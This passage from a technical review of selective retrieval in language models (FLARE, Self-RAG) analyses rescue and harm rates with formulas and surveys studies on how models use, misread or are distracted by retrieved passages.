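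| Accuracy | Passages often rescue ($r=0.8$) | Passages seldom rescue ($r=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always search | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Imperfect trigger | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Perfect trigger | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A perfect trigger beats always searching by 10 points in both columns, because it prevents the same harm, $kh$, in each. Raising the rescue rate from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 30 points to the perfect trigger's score, but a trigger can't produce that gain because it can't make the passages more useful.

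With the lower rescue rate, even the perfect trigger makes four out of five searches without correcting the answer. By definition, it searches whenever the model would be wrong alone, whether or not the passages would help. A trigger that also predicted which searches would succeed would be equally accurate with only a fifth as many searches.

When $r$ is 0.8, the imperfect trigger does worse than always searching, because it prevents 7 points of harm but misses 12 points of rescues. When $r$ is 0.2, it does better, because it prevents the same harm and misses only 3 points of rescues. Whether the trigger beats always searching therefore depends on how useful the passages are. In both cases, it halves the number of searches and beats searching for a random half of the questions, which would score 0.65 and 0.50 respectively.

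Dong and colleagues prove a general limit. The best possible choice for each question beats the better of always and never searching by exactly

$$\min\{(1-k)r,\;kh\}.$$

The first term is the share of all questions where retrieval turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the second is the share where it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Always searching is almost as accurate as a perfect trigger if the second share is small, and never searching is almost as accurate as one if the first share is small.

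The formula uses the same $r$ and $h$ for the questions a trigger selects as for all the others, but these rates may differ. Among the questions the model can already answer correctly, a trigger based on uncertainty selects those where the model is least confident, and a bad passage may be more likely to make it answer these wrongly. The calculation still works for a particular trigger if researchers measure both rates on the questions it selects.

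### What an uncertainty threshold leaves out

The same quantities show when a threshold on uncertainty is enough. Suppose the model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly alone. With retrieval, its chance becomes $p(1-h)+(1-p)r$. This is higher than $p$ when

$$p<\frac{r}{r+h}.$$

If $r$ and $h$ were the same for every question, a trigger could be based on $p$ alone. It would search when $p$ was below 0.8 in the first case above and below 0.5 in the second, so the right threshold depends on how often passages help and how often they do harm.

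FLARE's θ isn't directly comparable, because it applies to single tokens. Still, tuning θ on questions with known answers can adjust for the average rescue and harm rates. That could explain why Jiang and colleagues chose a lower θ for StrategyQA, where a single search made the model less accurate. But one threshold can't adjust for differences between questions, such as whether the collection covers the topic.

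Other parts of FLARE and Self-RAG can change $r$ and $h$ themselves. FLARE's forward-looking queries can raise $r$ by finding better documents, which seems to account for most of its gain on 2WikiMultihopQA. Self-RAG's training can raise $r$ by improving how the model reads passages, and choosing among several candidates can lower $h$.

### A low rescue rate has two possible causes

The model may fail to rescue a question because the retriever missed the answer or because the model didn't use a passage that supplied it. Let $g$ be the share of unknown questions for which the retriever finds a passage that supplies the answer. Let $u$ be the share of those that the model then gets right, and $v$ the share it gets right when the passages don't supply the answer. Then

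$$r=gu+(1-g)v.$$

Suppose $v$ is zero and $r$ is 0.2. The retriever might find the answer every time but the model use it only a fifth of the time, or the retriever might find it only a fifth of the time and the model use it whenever it is found. A trigger can't fix either problem. The first requires a model that uses retrieved passages better, and the second requires a better retriever or a larger collection.

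Dong and colleagues show that the rescue rate depends strongly on the retriever. They gave Qwen3-8B the same TriviaQA questions twice, once with five passages from a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, and once with five from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The rescue rate was about 73% with the pools and 32% with Wikipedia. The harm rate rose from 7% with the pools to 24% with Wikipedia, so it also depends on the retriever.

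To measure use separately, researchers have to give the model a gold passage, which sets $g$ to 1 and leaves $r=u$. This works only if the passage supplies the answer. The passage about *The Faculty* named Robert Rodriguez only as the director, so a model that failed to name him as the producer might still have used it correctly.

### What the original results do show

The original papers didn't run this test, but they did measure final accuracy, which depends on whether the model uses the passages. Since no trigger can beat $k+(1-k)r$, a system's accuracy sets a minimum for its rescue rate:

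$$r\ge\frac{\text{accuracy}-k}{1-k}.$$

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the GPT-3.5 model scored 28.2% alone and 51.0% with FLARE, so FLARE must have corrected at least 32% of the answers that the model got wrong alone. The smaller training run of Self-RAG scored 24.7% on PopQA without searching and 45.5% with searching, so retrieval must have corrected at least 28% of its wrong answers. These percentages also count questions for which the retriever found nothing useful, so both models clearly used many of the passages they received. For these models and datasets, it was reasonable to assume that retrieval would help.

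The assumption is less safe elsewhere, as Asai and colleagues' baselines show. Retrieval raised Alpaca 7B's score from 23.6% to 46.7% on PopQA, but only from 45.0% to 48.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On PubHealth, it lowered the score from 49.8% to 40.2%. Asai and colleagues observe that such baselines offer limited help on tasks where the model can't simply copy the answer from a passage. The passages may also have been less useful for those tasks, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from final accuracy alone.

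Jiang and colleagues ran their main FLARE experiments only on text-davinci-003. A smaller model might search at equally good moments and still fail to use the passages it retrieves. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) writes that a key assumption of both FLARE and Self-RAG is that models use passages effectively, and tests this by giving smaller models passages that contain the answer.

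## Do models use a passage that contains the answer?

Models usually use a passage if it answers the question and they read it in full. The main evidence against this comes from Pandey, who gave a 7-billion-parameter model a passage containing the answer to each question. The model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had got wrong without a passage. However, many of those passages may have mentioned the answer without answering the question, and even 1-billion-parameter models do far better with more suitable passages. Larger models still make mistakes when they have to combine several facts, or when they answer from a search snippet without opening the page.

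### Pandey's test of small models

Pandey tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Each model first answered without retrieval. Pandey classed the questions a model answered exactly right as known for that model, and the rest as unknown. Qwen2.5 7B, the largest model in the main test, answered 18.5% of the questions exactly right.

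For each question, Pandey then searched a collection of 500,000 Wikipedia passages for one that contained the reference answer and ranked it first. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions, and the results below cover only those. For comparison, the models also answered with passages from an ordinary embedding retriever.

| Exact match | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
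|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions, ordinary retrieval | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, answer passage first | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, ordinary retrieval | 0% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known questions, answer passage first | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

When the passage containing the answer came first, the 7B model had a rescue rate of 14.6% and a harm rate of 41.6%. The smallest model answered no questions correctly with retrieval, but it had answered only 11 correctly without it.

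To find the net effect, Pandey weighted the gain on unknown questions and the loss on known ones by each group's share of the questions. With ordinary retrieval, the 7B model gains 8.0 points on unknown questions, which adds 6.5 points overall because they make up 81.5% of the total. It loses 51.2 points on known questions, which subtracts 9.5 points overall, so the model scores 3.0 points lower than it does without retrieval.

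When the passage containing the answer comes first, the same calculation gives a gain of 4.2 points. A perfect trigger would have prevented all the losses and raised the gain to 11.9 points, but the model would still have answered about 70% of the questions incorrectly.

Pandey used automated rules to sort the 2,588 failures in which the model had a passage containing the answer. For the 7B model, 61% were irrelevant outputs, which had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. In one failure, the 3B model was asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in and wrote that Jutland is "a large body of water".

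Pandey also tried telling the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped. With ordinary retrieval, it scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the standard instruction and 19.5% without passages. Pandey concludes that small models are limited by how they use passages, not by the quality of retrieval.

### Did the passages answer the questions?

Pandey's gold passages only had to contain the answer string. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, chosen effectively at random by a hash of each article's title, so it would include the article that best answers a question about one time in fifty. Other articles may state the same fact, but that can hardly explain why the string search succeeded for 75.6% of the questions. Many of the gold passages probably contain the string without answering the question, as when a passage mentions Denmark but not Jutland.

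The embedding retriever, which looks for passages related to the question, was much less successful. Its top 20 passages contained the answer string for 38.2% of the Natural Questions and 30.6% of the HotpotQA questions, or about 34% overall. (The paper's main table gives 22.9%, apparently because it averages in 500 PopQA questions for which no method found an answer.) HotpotQA questions also combine facts from two articles, and a single 100-word passage will rarely contain both.

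A model is right to refuse to answer from a passage that doesn't answer the question. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it couldn't tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contains the name Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the passage could have been about one of his other musicals.

Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% changed exact match by at most one point. This is weak evidence that the passages were suitable, because removing the worst 15% would also make little difference if most of them were unsuitable.

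Exact-match scoring also makes the results look worse. The 3B model answered a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built by saying it "was constructed between 1887 and 1889", which counts as wrong because the reference answer is "1889". Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

Pandey gives no relaxed score for the known questions, where strict scoring may matter just as much. Those questions start at 100% because Pandey selected the ones the model answered with an exact match. The score can only fall, and it does so whenever a passage leads the model to give the same answer in a longer sentence. A useful control would be to ask the known questions again with a slightly different prompt and no passage, and count how many exact matches disappear.

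Part of the loss is probably real. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study in which, in more than 60% of cases, six models stopped giving their original correct answers after researchers added text to the prompt, whether or not the text was relevant.

The net loss of 3 points is the difference between two overall scores, so it doesn't depend on how Pandey split the questions. But it does depend on the small collection. On 200 questions from Natural Questions, Pandey found that BM25 retrieval lowered Llama 3.1 8B's exact match from 24.0% to 16.5%. Using the same model and BM25, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that retrieval raised containment accuracy on Natural Questions by 5 points. Whether retrieval helps or hurts can therefore depend on the collection and the scoring.

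Compression is another possible cause of the low scores. Pandey stored each weight of the four main models in only 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Llama ran at 16 bits and also did worse with ordinary retrieval, but Pandey didn't test it with the answer passages, so there is no uncompressed result to compare with the 14.6% figure.

### Tests with more suitable passages

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test for a passage. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so people can apply the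 label without knowing the reference answer.

Joren and colleagues labelled by hand whether the context was sufficient in 115 question-context pairs. Their labels agreed with simple string matching 80.9% of the time. Of the contexts that contained the answer string, 13% were insufficient. This share was probably much higher in Pandey's study, because Pandey searched the whole collection for the string, while Joren and colleagues used contexts closely related to the question.

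People judged the context sufficient for 63 of the 115 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85.7% of these correctly, and the weakest of the five models tested, Gemma 2 27B, answered 71.4%. Gemma answered most of the rest incorrectly, while Claude more often declined to answer. Some apparent errors in the wider study occurred because the context and the reference answer disagreed.

The smallest of these models is much larger than Pandey's. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models as small as 1 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 questions from news articles published within the previous day, and the models answered them with and without the source article. Human reviewers checked 100 of the answers against the articles and found them all correct. Because the news was so recent, the models could answer very few of the questions without the article.

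| | Without the article | With the article | Minimum rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 70.1% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8% | 74.7% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 82.9% | 82% |

The last column uses the bound from the previous section. These scores appear to be for open-ended answers, because guessing among four options would score about 25% even without the article.

This task is easier than using the results of most searches, because GPT-4.1 wrote each question from the article itself and the answers to the open-ended questions are short phrases copied from it. Even so, a 1-billion-parameter model probably couldn't do it if models of that size were generally unable to use what they read.

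*NanoKnow* (2026) tests passage quality more directly by keeping the models and questions the same. It uses nanochat, a family of very small language models, and questions from SQuAD. The models did better with the paragraph each question was written about than with a passage from their training data that also contained the answer. Every model gained a lot from the training-data passages too, and the smaller ones gained most.

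Ordinary retrieval can also help a model as small as Pandey's. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 32.0% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on MuSiQue. They used a language model to judge the answers, so a correct answer counted even if it was worded differently.

The strongest models can almost always find and use the facts they need in a short text. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) placed two facts among unrelated sentences in a text of about 2,000 tokens. Each question needed both facts, and the model had to cite the lines it used. Every frontier model got both the answer and the citations right in at least 98% of 100 trials. Real search results are likely to be harder, because the researchers chose unrelated sentences that models wouldn't confuse with the facts.

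*VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on pages from long documents with charts and other visual material. When the top three retrieved pages included all the necessary ones, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 1.9–4.2 points lower than when they received the necessary pages alone. When retrieval missed a necessary page, they scored 35–39 points lower, so retrieval was the main difficulty for these models.

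Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, losing 25.9 and 19.9 points even when retrieval had found everything. In 87% of those errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

### When the answer depends on several facts

Some questions have no single passage that contains the answer. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) tested an agent that sees the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and chooses up to six to read. A separate call to the same model then answers using only the question and the text the agent read. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini each answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

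Of the 6,000 answers, 2,758 weren't exact matches. The agent had read every necessary paragraph for 1,510 of these and had missed at least one for the other 1,248. With Haiku, the agent had read everything it needed for 368 of the 398 errors on 2WikiMultihopQA, but for only 220 of the 593 on MuSiQue, where it had more paragraphs to choose from and sometimes needed four of them.

To see how many of the 1,248 errors came from missing evidence, Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and asked for a new answer. This corrected 335 errors (27%). Asking again with the original paragraphs corrected only 17, so the improvement came almost entirely from the added text.

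In the other 913 cases, the model had all the necessary paragraphs and still didn't give an exact match. Some of these answers were probably right but worded differently, since the average F1 rose from 21.1 to 49.7. The questions were also harder than average, because the test included only those the system had already got wrong. The 27% therefore doesn't measure how often models use complete evidence in general.

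A model can have the facts it needs and still fail to combine them. In one example, the question is "Who was the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham?" The paragraphs identify Eleanor de Bohun as his mother and Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister. GPT-4.1 Mini, running in an agent called Reflexion that retries after a wrong answer, read both facts but named Eleanor as the aunt in all five attempts. In Diehl and Lim's system, the agent also answered incorrectly, but the separate call correctly named Mary.

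The separate call helped more widely in a test where the agent had to search 5.2 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Given the same collected text, its answers scored 21.2 F1 points higher than the agent's own with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points higher with Haiku. Part of the gain came from a rule that recorded an empty answer if the agent failed to submit one by its last turn. But the gain also suggests that a model's earlier mistakes can prevent it from using evidence it has already read.

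### Finding the right document isn't enough

*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that answer questions about a user from records of past conversations. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple embedding retriever found the conversation containing the necessary evidence for 279, but the system had answered only 59 of those correctly.

Long and colleagues repeated the comparison for 13 systems. Each system answered 69–88% of the 279 questions incorrectly, even though the retriever could find the right conversation. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is using evidence, not retrieving it.

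However, when the answering model received the relevant facts directly in a further test, it correctly answered 80–84% of the questions that each system had got wrong. The model could usually use the evidence once it had it, so the problem often seems to lie in picking out the relevant sentences from a retrieved conversation and presenting them clearly.

The test also used one retriever to evaluate all 13 systems, although some find evidence in other ways. Long and colleagues recognise that finding a conversation doesn't guarantee the answering model receives the relevant part. A hit rate measured on whole documents can therefore overstate how often the model is given the answer.

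*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found that presentation had a similar effect. When Qwen2.5 14B received the full text, an automatic classifier labelled 36% of its outputs as failures to locate the evidence. When it received only the retrieved evidence, the classifier labelled none of them that way. Gemma 3 12B's failures to locate the evidence also disappeared, but it failed to combine the pieces more often than the Qwen models did.

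### Answering without opening the page

A search agent often sees only the titles and short snippets of its results at first, and has to open a page to read it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Asked to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered that the claim was accurate, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

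For their main test, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, including footballers' clubs, company results and drug labels. They compared Luna with six configurations of open-weight models. For nearly every fact, each model received the same ten search results, which always included a page with the current value. The models could open pages or answer from the snippets.

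With search, accuracy on direct questions ranged from 85.8% for Qwen3 8B to 95.4% for gpt-oss-20b, excluding questions the model declined to answer. Luna scored 91.8%, compared with 23.3% without search on the questions it tried to answer. So the models used the new information most of the time.

Models were more likely to give the old value when they hadn't opened a page. Across all models and tasks, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it (8 of 632). The gap was wider for the open-weight models on sports, at 20.2% compared with 2.1%. One likely reason is that sports snippets often conflicted. For 72% of the sports facts, at least one snippet gave the current club, and for 70% at least one gave the old club.

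These figures alone don't show that opening a page prevents errors, because the models differed in how often they opened one. Qwen3 8B, the least accurate, answered from snippets 76% of the time, while gpt-oss-120b did so 2.6% of the time. A second experiment gives better evidence because it changes what the same model receives. Walters and colleagues asked three models to check 50 claims that named an athlete's former club.

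| Outdated claims the model accepted | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages available to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures and made no errors when the page was already in the prompt, so its failures came from not reading the page. Putting the page in the prompt halved Qwen's errors, but Qwen still accepted eight false claims that the page contradicted.

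Surprisingly, Qwen made only one error without evidence. Perhaps it didn't confirm claims it couldn't check, but accepted more of them when given search results naming the old club. If so, the search results introduced new errors.

Walters and colleagues also tested whether models lose track of the question while reading. They gave the models lists of facts with one outdated line, and repeated the whole prompt after each page the model opened. Repeating the prompt corrected 41 of 157 earlier failures. They don't report a second run without the repeated prompt, so some of these corrections may be due to chance.

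### Why the old answer can win

Walters and colleagues looked for an explanation inside three of the open-weight models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer's output, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The Jacobian lens does the same, but first adjusts the output for the approximate effect of the remaining layers.

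The researchers wrote two prompts for each athlete. Both listed several facts, including the old club, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". One prompt also included Gordon's current Wikipedia page, which says that he plays for Barcelona. At each layer, they measured how much adding the page changed the score of each club:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{new}}&=\text{score}(\text{new club}\mid\text{page})-\text{score}(\text{new club}\mid\text{no page})\\
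\Delta_{\text{old}}&=\text{score}(\text{old club}\mid\text{page})-\text{score}(\text{old club}\mid\text{no page}).
\end{aligned}$$

In one of Qwen's later layers, the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered the score of his old club, Newcastle United, by 6.0. Qwen then answered "Barcelona." The next table gives the average changes in the upper third of the layers, measured with the logit lens. The scales differ between models, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

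| | Answers: new / old club | New club's score when the answer was new / old | Old club's score when the answer was new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 / 9 | +19.0 / +5.7 | −21.2 / −0.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 / 34 | +2.3 / +0.9 | −2.4 / −0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 / 13 | +9.5 / +3.4 | −7.4 / −2.4 |

When a model kept the old club, the page had still raised the new club's score, but by less than in the successful cases, and had lowered the old club's score by much less. In Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, the new club was typically ahead for part of the upper layers before the old club overtook it.

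The readouts don't show what caused the failures, because Walters and colleagues didn't use activation patching, which alters a model's internal values to see whether its answer changes. Weak suppression of the old club might cause the wrong answer, or something else, such as the model's especially high confidence in the old club, might cause both. The readouts are also imperfect, agreeing with the model's answer only about 85% of the time in the second-to-last layer.

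The prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the page contradicted other text in the prompt as well as the model's memory. This may have made a large difference. Here, gpt-oss-20b kept the old club in 34 of 57 cases, but it accepted only one of 50 outdated claims in the earlier test with the page in the prompt.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that earlier causal experiments point to two mechanisms behind models' failure to use a passage. Some attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, fail to retain what they should copy from the passage. Feed-forward layers also add too much of the model's stored answer and overwrite the passage's information. But these failures may be uncommon in simple cases. When the prompt contained one source and no reminder of the stored answer, four of the five models followed the source about 94–100% of the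 time.

A model can also answer with an old fact when its weights contain the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found such cases in four open-weight models, and adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. Walters and colleagues included the date in every prompt of their main test, but the facts they tested had changed after training, so the date could indicate that a model's information might be old but couldn't supply the new value.

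Retrieved evidence may be less likely to override a model's stored knowledge in some specialised subjects. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) divided medical questions into reasoning steps called facets. In 28.4% of the facets, the models ignored the retrieved evidence and relied on stored knowledge, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0%. Banerjee and colleagues also found that even recent models became much less reliable at citing evidence when it contradicted what they had learned.

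### How much size, passage quality and reading depth matter

When one passage clearly states the answer, model size seems to matter less than Pandey's results suggest. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of a larger model levelled off at around 3–4 billion parameters when the source article was in the prompt. The choice of model matters more when the model has to combine facts. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 83.4% of MuSiQue questions with sufficient context, while Gemma 2 27B answered 23.3%.

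Passage quality has a large effect even on small models, so a low rescue rate doesn't by itself show that a model can't use what it retrieves. The 2022 PopQA results fit this, since most of the errors GPT-3 made with retrieval came from passages that lacked the answer.

How much of a source the model reads matters mainly for search agents, which can skip opening a page. FLARE and Self-RAG put the text of the retrieved passages directly into the prompt, but they can still retrieve a passage that contains the right words without answering the question.

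## Does retrieving selectively avoid distraction?

Retrieving selectively avoids only some distraction. A trigger prevents distraction by skipping the search, so it protects only answers that the model already knows. In tests on six datasets, the best uncertainty scores achieved between 6% and 41% of the gain a perfect trigger would have had over always searching. The trigger offers no protection when the system does search, and some evidence suggests that good passages are scarcest for the questions that lead to a search.

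### What makes a passage distracting

Suppose a user asks which university Joe Biden attended. A random passage might be about volcanoes, and a related one might describe his years in the Senate without mentioning a university. A passage about his professorship at the University of Pennsylvania is worse because it contains a plausible wrong answer.

*MUDDLE* traces the early research on distracting passages. Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that irrelevant text easily distracts language models. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues gave models a passage with the answer and added documents that ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. Adding one such document lowered accuracy by up to 25%, and adding more lowered it further.

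Random documents had the opposite effect in some of their tests, raising accuracy by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that this benefit disappeared for several modern instruction-tuned models and was much smaller for Llama 3. It attributes most of the original gain to the settings used to run the models.

Random text can also do harm. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added one unhelpful text to each question in three retrieval datasets, either a random document or a misleading one that a language model wrote for that question. Each cell below gives the score with no added text, with random text and with misleading text.

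| Score (%), none / random / misleading | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |

Misleading text did more harm than random text in eight of the nine cases, but the loss varied widely. Gemini's score fell 50 points on MuSiQue and less than 2 on SealQA. Ordinary search results probably do less damage than the misleading text, since nobody writes them to mislead a model on a particular question.

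*Sieve and Sage* (2026) altered only one document in a set that was sufficient to answer the question. On MedQA, which uses medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the altered document introduced a conflict, and to 24.6% when it was adversarial. Those percentages match 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the sample may have been very small.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

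Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, treat distraction as a matter of degree. They give a model a question $q$ and a passage $p$ that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p).$$

A model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also gets a high score, even if the passage hasn't misled it. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

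One of their questions is which film features the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). Claude wrote a passage for the test stating that many people believe, "though it's not actually correct", that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon 3 3B but 0.04 on Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon named the wrong film even when its prompt also contained a passage about the right one.

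The researchers paired the gold passage for each Natural Questions item with either a weak distractor (distracting effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8) to see how much such passages matter when the answer is available.

| | Accuracy with the gold passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
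| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered the scores of these models and two Falcon models by about 6 to 12 points. Larger models lost less, but even the 70B model lost 6.

A stronger retriever finds the answer more often, but when it fails, its results are more misleading. Among passages without the answer, the highest-ranked were the most distracting, and adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top ones even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues reason that a passage that misleads the retriever is also likely to mislead the model that reads it.

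### A few bad passages can do most of the damage

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of distracting passages in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained one gold passage. The rest combined hard distractors, which were BM25 results that didn't contain the answer, with either harmless filler or random text. Accuracy usually fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, then much more slowly. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy.

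Their explanation uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. Each passage gets a score $s$ and competes for attention in proportion to $e^{s}$. In simplified form, with $n_d$ distracting passages and $n_w$ weak ones of equal length, the gold passage's share is

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s_g}}{e^{s_g}+n_d\,e^{s_d}+n_w\,e^{s_w}}.$$

Suppose the gold passage has an attention score of 9, each distracting passage 8 and each weak one 1. Alongside 100 weak passages, the gold passage gets 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of the weak passages with distracting ones cuts its share to 21%, and replacing the other 90 cuts it to 3%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the first ten distracting passages.

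By the same logic, removing half of the distractors after a search helps little. Accuracy recovered substantially only when almost none remained. Skipping the search avoids all of them, which gives a trigger an advantage over a filter, but only if the model can answer without the gold passage. The effect may be weaker for FLARE and Self-RAG because their prompts are much shorter than those tested.

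### What a trigger can't protect

When a model can already answer a question correctly, retrieved text can distract it into a wrong answer, and selective retrieval prevents this by skipping the search. FLARE's results on StrategyQA fit this, since accuracy fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search.

When the model doesn't know the answer to a question, distraction can only do harm by preventing a rescue. Even if the retriever finds a gold passage, a misleading one beside it can lead the model to a wrong answer, as happened with the song. This lowers the rescue rate $r$, and even a perfect trigger leaves $r$ unchanged. Self-RAG's grading of separate candidates addresses this loss more directly than its Retrieve token does.

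The problem would be worse if good passages were also scarcer for the questions a model can't answer alone. The PopQA results in *When Not to Trust Language Models* suggest that they are. Combining the hit rates for the four groups of questions shows how often the top passage contained the answer:

| | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|
| Questions GPT-3 knew | 63% |
| Questions GPT-3 didn't know | 31% |

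The retriever was about half as likely to find the answer when GPT-3 couldn't answer correctly without retrieval as when it could. This is probably because models tend to be most accurate about famous people and places, which also have the most text written about them. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a common answer such as "United States" is easy to guess and likely to appear in a passage by chance.

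The same figures show that, of the questions GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval, it got about 7% wrong when the passage contained the answer and about 68% wrong when it didn't.

Dong and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They gave two sizes of Qwen3 the same questions and the same top five Wikipedia passages, and reported rescues and harms as shares of all questions. The rates below are rescues divided by the share of questions each model got wrong without the passages, and harms divided by the share it got right without them.

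| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, rescue rate | 32% | 29% |
| TriviaQA, harm rate | 24% | 23% |
| Natural Questions, rescue rate | 22% | 19% |
| Natural Questions, harm rate | 35% | 36% |

The larger model answers more questions correctly without searching, so the ones it still gets wrong are presumably harder, and the passages help it correct slightly fewer of them. That fits the idea that good passages are scarce for hard questions, although the two models may also use passages differently. I find it more surprising that quadrupling the model's size hardly changed the harm rates. Because the 32B model had more right answers to lose, searching for every TriviaQA question lowered its accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%.

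Retrievers also have blind spots. *With Argus Eyes* took random Wikipedia entities, mixed each with 799 others, and searched for it using text about related entities. Contriever, the retriever in the PopQA study, ranked the right entity in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The test shows that some subjects are hard to retrieve, but it didn't measure whether language models also know little about the entities Contriever misses.

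### How much harm a perfect trigger would prevent

Results from Moskvoretskii and colleagues' test of 35 methods can be used to calculate how often retrieval helps and how often it hurts on six datasets. The perfect trigger's gain in accuracy over never searching is the share of questions the model answers correctly only with retrieval, and its gain over always searching is the share the model answers correctly only without it.

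On Natural Questions, for example, retrieval corrected the answers to 16.2% of all questions (60.8 − 44.6) and made 11.2% wrong that had been right (60.8 − 49.6). The net gain was only 5 points, though more than a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong. The rescue rate, the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrected, is 16.2 / 55.4, or about 29%. The harm rate, the share of right answers that it made wrong, is 11.2 / 44.6, or about 25%.

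| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | Never search | Always search | Perfect trigger | Rescued | Spoiled | Rescue rate, r | Harm rate, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 60.8% | 16.2% | 11.2% | 29% | 25% |
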